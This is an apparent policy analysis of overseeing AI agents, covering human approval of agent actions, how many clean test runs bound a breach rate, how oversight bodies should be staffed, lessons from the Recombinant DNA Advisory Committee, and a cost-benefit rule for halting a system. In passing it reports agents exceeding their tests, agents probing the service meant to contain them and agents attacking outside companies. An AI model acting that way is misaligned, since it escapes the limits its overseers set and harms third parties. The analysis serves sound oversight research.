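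The information in the request probably matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a script called "setup" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most requests in commercial products are a single line containing the raw command.

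Yan's study used plain language instead. She had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. That is far higher than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, but the tasks were too different to attribute the gap to the wording alone.

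Yan's participants were not more careful when they were asked less often. Another group first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The study doesn't establish why, but people who have written their own rules may assume that the rules already protect them.

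*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. A regulator could guard against this by requiring tests of the approvers as well as the agent. The deployer would occasionally insert fake requests, such as a payment to an unknown account, and measure how many the approvers caught. If they caught too few, the deployer would have to show them fewer requests, explain each one better or narrow what the agent may do.

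Approving a plan may also work better than approving each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections must be about preferences rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. For the invoice agent, a manager could approve one list of the day's payments, and the software would block any others.

### How many clean runs are enough

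In the UK test of July 2026, agents went beyond the test in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is wide, from about 4.5% to 14%. This interval uses Wilson's formula, which suits small rates better than the usual textbook approximation. The calculation treats the runs as independent, which they were not, so the true uncertainty is larger.

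A regulator would want a much lower rate than 8%, and proving a low rate takes many runs. The reasoning is the same as for California's test miles. If the breach rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no breach in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 2,995

This is where the 3,000 tasks in the drafted rule come from. The number of runs grows in proportion as the permitted rate falls:

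| Rate the test rules out | Clean runs needed | Breaches a day at that rate, with a million runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 10 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 1 |

A company that processes 200 invoices a day might accept a breach rate of 1 in 1,000, or one breach every five days, if the sums are small. For a developer whose agents make a million runs a day, the same test with no breaches is compatible with 1,000 breaches a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show it. A limit should therefore set the number of test runs according to how often the agent will run and how much damage one breach could do.

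If a breach occurs, the tester should not keep testing until the average looks acceptable. The rule can allow for one breach by requiring about 4,740 runs instead of 2,995, but it has to include this allowance before testing starts.

Skilled attackers can get more evidence from fewer runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares random tests with attempts to make a system misbehave. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time on an unsafe system and 10% of the time on a safe one, a single failed attack is nine times as likely if the system is safe. A tester would need about 4,400 clean random runs to get equally strong evidence that a breach rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But interpreting a failed attack this way requires knowing how often the attack succeeds on safe and unsafe systems, and nobody knows that for a new kind of agent.

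A clean record also supports a weaker claim if agents can build on earlier attempts. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four stages, where an agent has failed all ten tries at each stage. They want 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. The record supports that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual stages if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps the stages it has passed. The agents in the UK test and at OpenAI left things behind for one another, so regulators should not assume that each failure means starting again from nothing.

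Developers' published results are often hard to use in such calculations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares what was counted in some of them. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each, so "no breaches" means something different in each case. Similarly, running one invoice through a system 3,000 times would reveal little about how it would handle 3,000 different invoices.

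Applying any of these figures to actual use requires assuming that the tests resemble it, and the CoinRun agent shows that they may not. The UK figure of 8.2%, for example, doesn't apply to ordinary customers, who use the models with the developers' filters on. More runs of the same kind would narrow the interval but wouldn't make the test more realistic. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues need a similar assumption to apply their results outside the test, and they state that the test cannot check it.

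A deployer can make the assumption more plausible by drawing test cases from its own records, including the awkward ones people would rather leave out, and continuing to check a random sample once the agent is in use. But the reviewers have to notice the breaches. If they miss as many as Anthropic's testers did, 3,000 runs with no reported breach rule out only a true rate above about 1 in 136. With a checker that catches 89% of breaches, the same record rules out a rate above about 1 in 890.

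## Members, access and powers

Even a well-written limit leaves some decisions to people. Someone has to judge whether the tests resembled real use, how serious a breach was, and when a suspended agent may have its tools back. Existing and proposed bodies differ on who makes these decisions, what they can see and what they can order:

| Question | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and terms | Directors from the developer's own group decide, as at OpenAI | Outside institutions choose members for fixed terms, as the UN does for its scientific panel |
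| Conflicts of interest | Engineers from competing developers help to set the criteria, as under SB 813 | Nobody who depends on a developer may serve, as on the EU's scientific panel |
| Funding | The developer pays, as with Illinois's auditors | Taxpayers pay, as with AISI |
| Access | The developer agrees what outsiders may see, as with embedded evaluators | Officials can demand documents and test the model, as in the EU |
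| Burden of proof | The company must show that its system is safe enough, as in California's permits for driverless cars | Officials must show that a system is dangerous, as under the FRONTIER Act |
| Emergency powers | Officials act first and hold a hearing later, as California's DMV can | A judge must agree first, as in Anthropic's draft bill |
| Appeal | The agency reviews its own order, as at the DMV | A court reviews the decision, as with EU fines |
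| The state's own systems | Military and national security systems are exempt, as under the EU's AI Act | The rules cover public bodies too, as the UK committee proposes |

The side with the burden of proof loses if testers can't agree, so the choice of who bears it matters most when there is little evidence, as is normal for a new model. Companies prefer tests they expect to pass, so a body that puts the burden on them has to choose the tests itself.

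Gaube and colleagues argue that people who oversee an AI system can intervene only if they understand when to act and have enough control to do it. A legal right to documents gives officials that understanding only if they know what to ask for, and after the Cruise crash the DMV at first did not. A body would learn more if developers had to send it certain records automatically, such as every alert that staff closed without stopping a test. But keeping several developers' security records in one place would attract spies and thieves, so the body would need good security before it received them.

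Governments have an understandable reason to exempt their armed forces, since an enemy can use published limits on a military system to predict its behavior. But the exemption also prevents the body from examining some of the most dangerous systems. One compromise is to let a few members with security clearance examine secret systems and report to a legislative committee. The public would then have to trust these members' judgments without being able to read their reasons.

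### Terms of reference for a European agency

Stahl, Rodrigues and colleagues wrote terms of reference for an expert body of this kind in *A European Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They revised their first draft in 2020 after a meeting with 13 members of a stakeholder board, a focus group of five experts, and ten interviews with policymakers, legal advisers, industry experts and others. Consulting so few people can reveal gaps in a design but can't show that the agency would work.

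The agency would be legally separate from the European Commission. Its main parts would be:

- a Management Board, which adopts the agency's decisions and controls its budget;
- an Executive Board, which drafts opinions and recommendations;
- a scientific and technical committee, which guides the work and keeps its quality high;
- an advisory committee of companies and civil society groups, particularly those that represent vulnerable people;
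- a network of national authorities, which exchanges information with the agency.

Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments, would appoint the Management Board for four-year terms, renewable once. Stahl and colleagues contradict themselves on the number of seats, saying both that the Council gets one more than the others and that all three get the same number. Renewal is a weakness because a member who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. A single term of seven or eight years would avoid this but keep a poor appointee in place for longer.

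Suppose the agency thought that companies should approve every payment an AI agent makes if nobody can recall the money. Under these terms, the process might go like this:

1. The Executive Director sets up a working group on payment agents, after consulting the advisory committee.
2. The scientific and technical committee examines the evidence, such as how often agents pay the wrong account.
3. Companies and consumer groups comment through the advisory committee.
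4. The Executive Board drafts a recommendation.
5. The Management Board adopts it.
6. EU institutions and national authorities decide whether to do anything about it.

The agency could not insist on the last step, because Stahl and colleagues gave it "mainly soft law powers". It could identify potential red lines, develop criteria for assessing risk and advise enforcement authorities, but it could not fine a company or stop a system. They mention that an independent regulator could demand the technical details of algorithms, but they do not list this power among the agency's functions.

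The agency would also run an alert system to warn national authorities of direct or indirect risks to human life and health. An agent that emptied a company's bank account would probably not qualify, and the break-in at Hugging Face would qualify only if "indirect" were read broadly. To use these terms for operational limits, legislators would have to widen the range of risks the alerts cover, add compulsory access to records, and decide who could issue a stop order and who would hear an appeal.

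SHERPA, the research project behind the proposal, recommended guaranteed funding, which would prevent a government from cutting the agency's budget in response to an unwelcome opinion. It also recommended that the agency start work as soon as possible, if necessary as a pilot, which would let people find faults in the design early. But the staff of a pilot have to please whoever decides whether to make it permanent, and this could undo some of the independence that guaranteed funding protects.

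The Commission's draft AI Act of 2021 proposed a much smaller AI Board, with a staff of about five and no standing scientific committee. Legislators later added the scientific panel, which partly fills that gap. Stahl and colleagues also ask how to tell whether a new body has achieved its purpose, but leave the answer to further research.

### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

An American committee on genetic engineering provides some evidence on that question, because its first limits turned out too strict. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that they might accidentally turn a harmless microbe into a dangerous one. In July 1974, a panel of the National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to postpone certain experiments. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this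 research, to create an advisory committee. NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) that October.

*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982), describes how RAC drafted rules that the NIH director issued in June 1976. The rules banned some experiments and required containment for others according to the suspected risk. Containment was both physical (equipment and procedures that keep microbes inside the laboratory) and biological (strains unlikely to survive outside it). At first the rules bound only researchers with NIH funding, but other federal agencies soon adopted them and most companies complied voluntarily.

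NIH then relaxed the rules in stages:

- In January 1979, a full revision exempted many experiments and reduced the containment for others.
- In January 1980, NIH lowered the containment for some work with *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain of bacteria that researchers used in about 80% of studies. Many of them now had to notify only a local safety committee.
- In July 1981, NIH exempted research with K-12 from the rules.
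- In February 1982, RAC considered turning the rules into a voluntary code, but voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

The first of these steps came late. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, later wrote that the rules clearly needed revision within six months but stayed practically frozen for two and a half years. He gives two main reasons in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. The molecular biologists who wrote the rules had not consulted enough experts on infections, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. NIH had also issued the rules without a procedure for changing them or any discretion to make minor changes. He defends NIH on other points, so these admissions are fairly credible.

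The 1978 revision, which took effect the following January, dealt with both problems. NIH had to publish each proposed change at least 30 days before a public RAC meeting, and the director then made the final decision. The committee gained 14 members, six of whom were not biologists. The cabinet secretary above the NIH director took over appointing members.

A committee that sets limits on AI agents needs experts on the harm it is trying to prevent as well as on the technology. People who build models may know how often a model errs but not how fraudsters move money or how long a bank has to reverse a transfer, so they should not set payment limits alone.

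*Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* recounts that by 1982, laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe and RAC's original task was winding down. The committee then began reviewing proposals to transfer genes into people. The FDA also oversaw these treatments as the medicines regulator, and by 1997 it alone could approve the trials. That left RAC with an advisory role, according to the timeline in the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014). After Jesse Gelsinger, a trial participant, died in 1999, NIH responded by having RAC give its advice before local committees reviewed a proposal.

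The revival didn't last. Finch and Gostin (2026) report in *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* that only about 1% of proposals needed RAC's review after NIH narrowed the criteria in 2016. In April, 2019, NIH ended the submission of proposals, partly to remove reporting that duplicated other requirements (NIH, 2019). A successor committee with a broader remit last met in September 2025, after the government decided to close it, citing efficiency.

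RAC had expertise and a public forum, but the FDA had the legal power to approve a trial. Once both were examining the same trials, RAC's extra review was hard to justify. NIH could also end RAC's role by amending its own guidelines, without asking Congress. An AI committee that only advised would be vulnerable in the same way if a regulator with binding powers took over its subject.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. K-12 bacteria stayed much the same from year to year, so a safe experiment in 1977 was good evidence that a similar one would be safe in 1981. A year of safe use is weaker evidence about the next AI model, which may have abilities the old one lacked. OpenAI's agents also studied the service that was supposed to contain them for weaknesses, while bacteria can escape through a leak but can't look for one. Finally, the early fears about DNA remained conjecture, whereas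 AI agents have already attacked outside companies. This stronger evidence of danger might justify stricter limits.

NIH also had leverage through its research funding that an AI body would lack. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains that an institution that takes federal money for this research must now follow the guidelines in all such work, including privately funded projects. The guidelines could therefore bind most researchers without being law. The largest AI developers raise their money privately, so a government would need to pass legislation or withhold some other benefit, such as public contracts.

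### Learning or capture

RAC's history also shows why regulatory capture is hard to recognise. Biologists wrote strict rules for biologists and then relaxed them, at one point after a letter from the local safety committees of research institutions, and a captured regulator might have done the same. Hammond (2020), in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*, describes the system as scientific "self-regulation" and notes that most of the committee's experts came from universities. An essay carried by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that self-governance may protect scientists' freedom at first but eventually leads to distrust.

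Learning seems the better explanation for the changes up to 1982. The committee had added outsiders before most of them, it discussed proposals in public, and it refused to make the rules voluntary. Above all, the hazards people had feared from E. coli K-12 did not appear. An AI body could do the equivalent by stating in advance what evidence would justify a looser limit. Outsiders could then check whether the body had that evidence when it loosened a limit or was only responding to lobbying.

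Capture is a greater danger for AI because much of the expertise sits in the companies that the body would regulate. It doesn't require bribery. An official may hope for a job at a developer, depend on its engineers to explain how a model works, or gradually come to share their view of which risks are realistic. The available remedies all have costs:

- The body can exclude anyone with a financial interest in a developer. Suppose 200 people could judge the behaviour of a frontier model, and 150 of them work for developers or own their shares. A strict ban would leave 50 candidates for every regulator and evaluator in the world.
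- It can bar members from joining a developer for a year or two after they leave. Some specialists would then refuse to serve, unless the body paid them for the waiting period.
- The government can fund the body through a compulsory levy on all developers, so that none of them can punish it by withholding money. However, if the levy rises with the industry's revenue, the body gains when the industry grows.
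- The body can hire its own engineers and buy enough computing power to repeat developers' tests. This would reduce its dependence on their explanations, but it is expensive, and the engineers would need raises to keep them from leaving.
- It can publish its votes and reasons, including dissents. Companies would then worry about their secrets. Fredrickson mentions that NIH had only a limited ability to protect confidential data that companies submitted to RAC, which gave them a reason to hold it back.

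A body could also let developers' engineers testify but not vote. Its members would hear from the people who know most, and could question one developer's engineers about testimony from another's. Competitors have a reason to expose each other's mistakes, but not the risks they all prefer to play down.

### A body that forbids too much

A regulator can also be too cautious. Journalists and legislators know whom to blame if an approved system causes a disaster, but when officials keep a useful system off the market, the people it would have helped usually never find out. Suppose a system would bring the public $100 million in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million, so approving the system is worth $90 million on average. An official who would be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for the benefits may still reject it.

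In a loosely similar case from 1988, the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) split over the first proposal to put foreign genes into patients, and the NIH director asked for a unanimous decision. The researchers sent more data, and in December the committee approved the trial by 13 votes to none, with one abstention. An activist's lawsuit then delayed it again. *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*, a memoir by one of the researchers, dates the first treatment to 22 May 1989, seven months after the director's request.

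The memoirist found the demand strange because he could rarely get his own group to agree on contentious issues. A unanimity rule lets the most cautious member decide. But the Institute of Medicine's timeline also records controversy over the researchers' reluctance to give RAC safety information it had requested, so excessive caution was probably not the only cause of the delay.

One remedy is to make restrictions expire unless the body renews them with fresh reasons, as with emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act. Another is to require officials to publish an estimate of the downsides of a refusal, including the benefits people would lose. A deadline for decisions also helps, but its effect depends on what happens when officials miss it. Under automatic approval, a company can send officials more documents than they can review in time, while under automatic refusal, officials can reject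 an application by doing nothing.

### When to halt a system

An overcautious body halts systems too readily and a captured one too rarely. A simple rule makes the comparison explicit:

halt if p × H > C

Here p is the probability that the system will cause the harm if it keeps running, H is the size of the harm, and C is the cost of halting. If a halt costs $100 million and the harm would be $1 billion, the threshold is $100 million ÷ $1 billion, or 10%. At a probability of 15%, the expected harm is $150 million, so the body should halt the system. At 5%, the expected harm is $50 million, so the body should let it keep running.

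This assumes that a halt removes the whole risk. If thieves already have a copy of the model, a halt might reduce the probability of harm only from 12% to 4%. The benefit would then be 8% of $1 billion, or $80 million, which is less than the cost.

The threshold also shifts if the person deciding doesn't bear all the costs, even if they sincerely believe they are balancing costs and benefits. A developer that expects to pay for only $200 million of the damage would keep the system running until the probability of harm reached 50%. An official who would get the full blame for the harm, but feels only a tenth of the cost of halting, would stop the system at 1%.

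Staff should need less evidence to pause a test when pausing costs little compared with the harm it could prevent. Suppose that pausing a cybersecurity test for a day costs $100,000, while a break-in at another company could cost $10 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 1%, so staff should pause the test even if they think the alert is very probably false. This reasoning supports OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, although the pauses would soon become expensive for a team that received such alerts every hour.

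People will dispute the probability. Suppose the developer puts it at 2% and an independent evaluator at 20%. If the body gives the two estimates equal weight, the average is 11%, just above the 10% needed for a halt. If it gives the evaluator's estimate 40% of the weight, the average is 9.2% and the system keeps running. Such a small difference in trust shouldn't decide the matter, but under the formula it does. The burden of proof can settle it instead. A developer that had to show the probability was below 10% would probably lose, and so would an official who had to show it was above 10%.

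A short pause to gather evidence may be better than either running the system or halting it fully. Suppose the two estimates are equally likely to be right, and a few days of testing would reveal which one is. Without the tests, running the system has an expected cost of $110 million, and a full halt costs $100 million. With the tests, the body would halt the system if the evaluator was right, at a cost of $100 million, and let it run if the developer was right, with an expected harm of $20 million. The average is $60 million, which is $40 million less than a full halt, so the pause is worthwhile if it costs less than $40 million. Real tests are less conclusive and therefore worth less, but the example shows why a body might need the power to order a brief stop before it has a strong case for a long one.

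The rule also changes if people can stop the harm once it starts. Suppose the $1 billion in harm would build up at $10 million a day and staff would notice after three days. If the harm occurred, it would cost $30 million plus $100 million for the halt, or $130 million in total. Waiting is therefore cheaper on average unless the probability of harm is above about 77%. This is a good argument for monitoring a system over halting it in advance, but only if the monitoring works.

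Monitoring can't provide that protection when the harm is irreversible. If an agent has published instructions for making a pathogen, nobody can retrieve every copy, so stopping the agent afterwards prevents little of the damage. The harm may also be far larger. For a harm of $100 billion, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and few evaluators could reliably distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%. If people treat a harm as infinitely bad, the threshold falls to zero and the rule forbids everything that carries any risk of it.

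Halting a model can also do irreversible harm. If the model would have helped find a medicine a year earlier, some patients will die because of the delay. A body therefore won't always have a reversible option. For the worst harms, a legislature could set the highest probability it is willing to accept and leave experts to estimate whether a system exceeds it. The estimates would still be rough, but voters would know who had decided how much risk to take.
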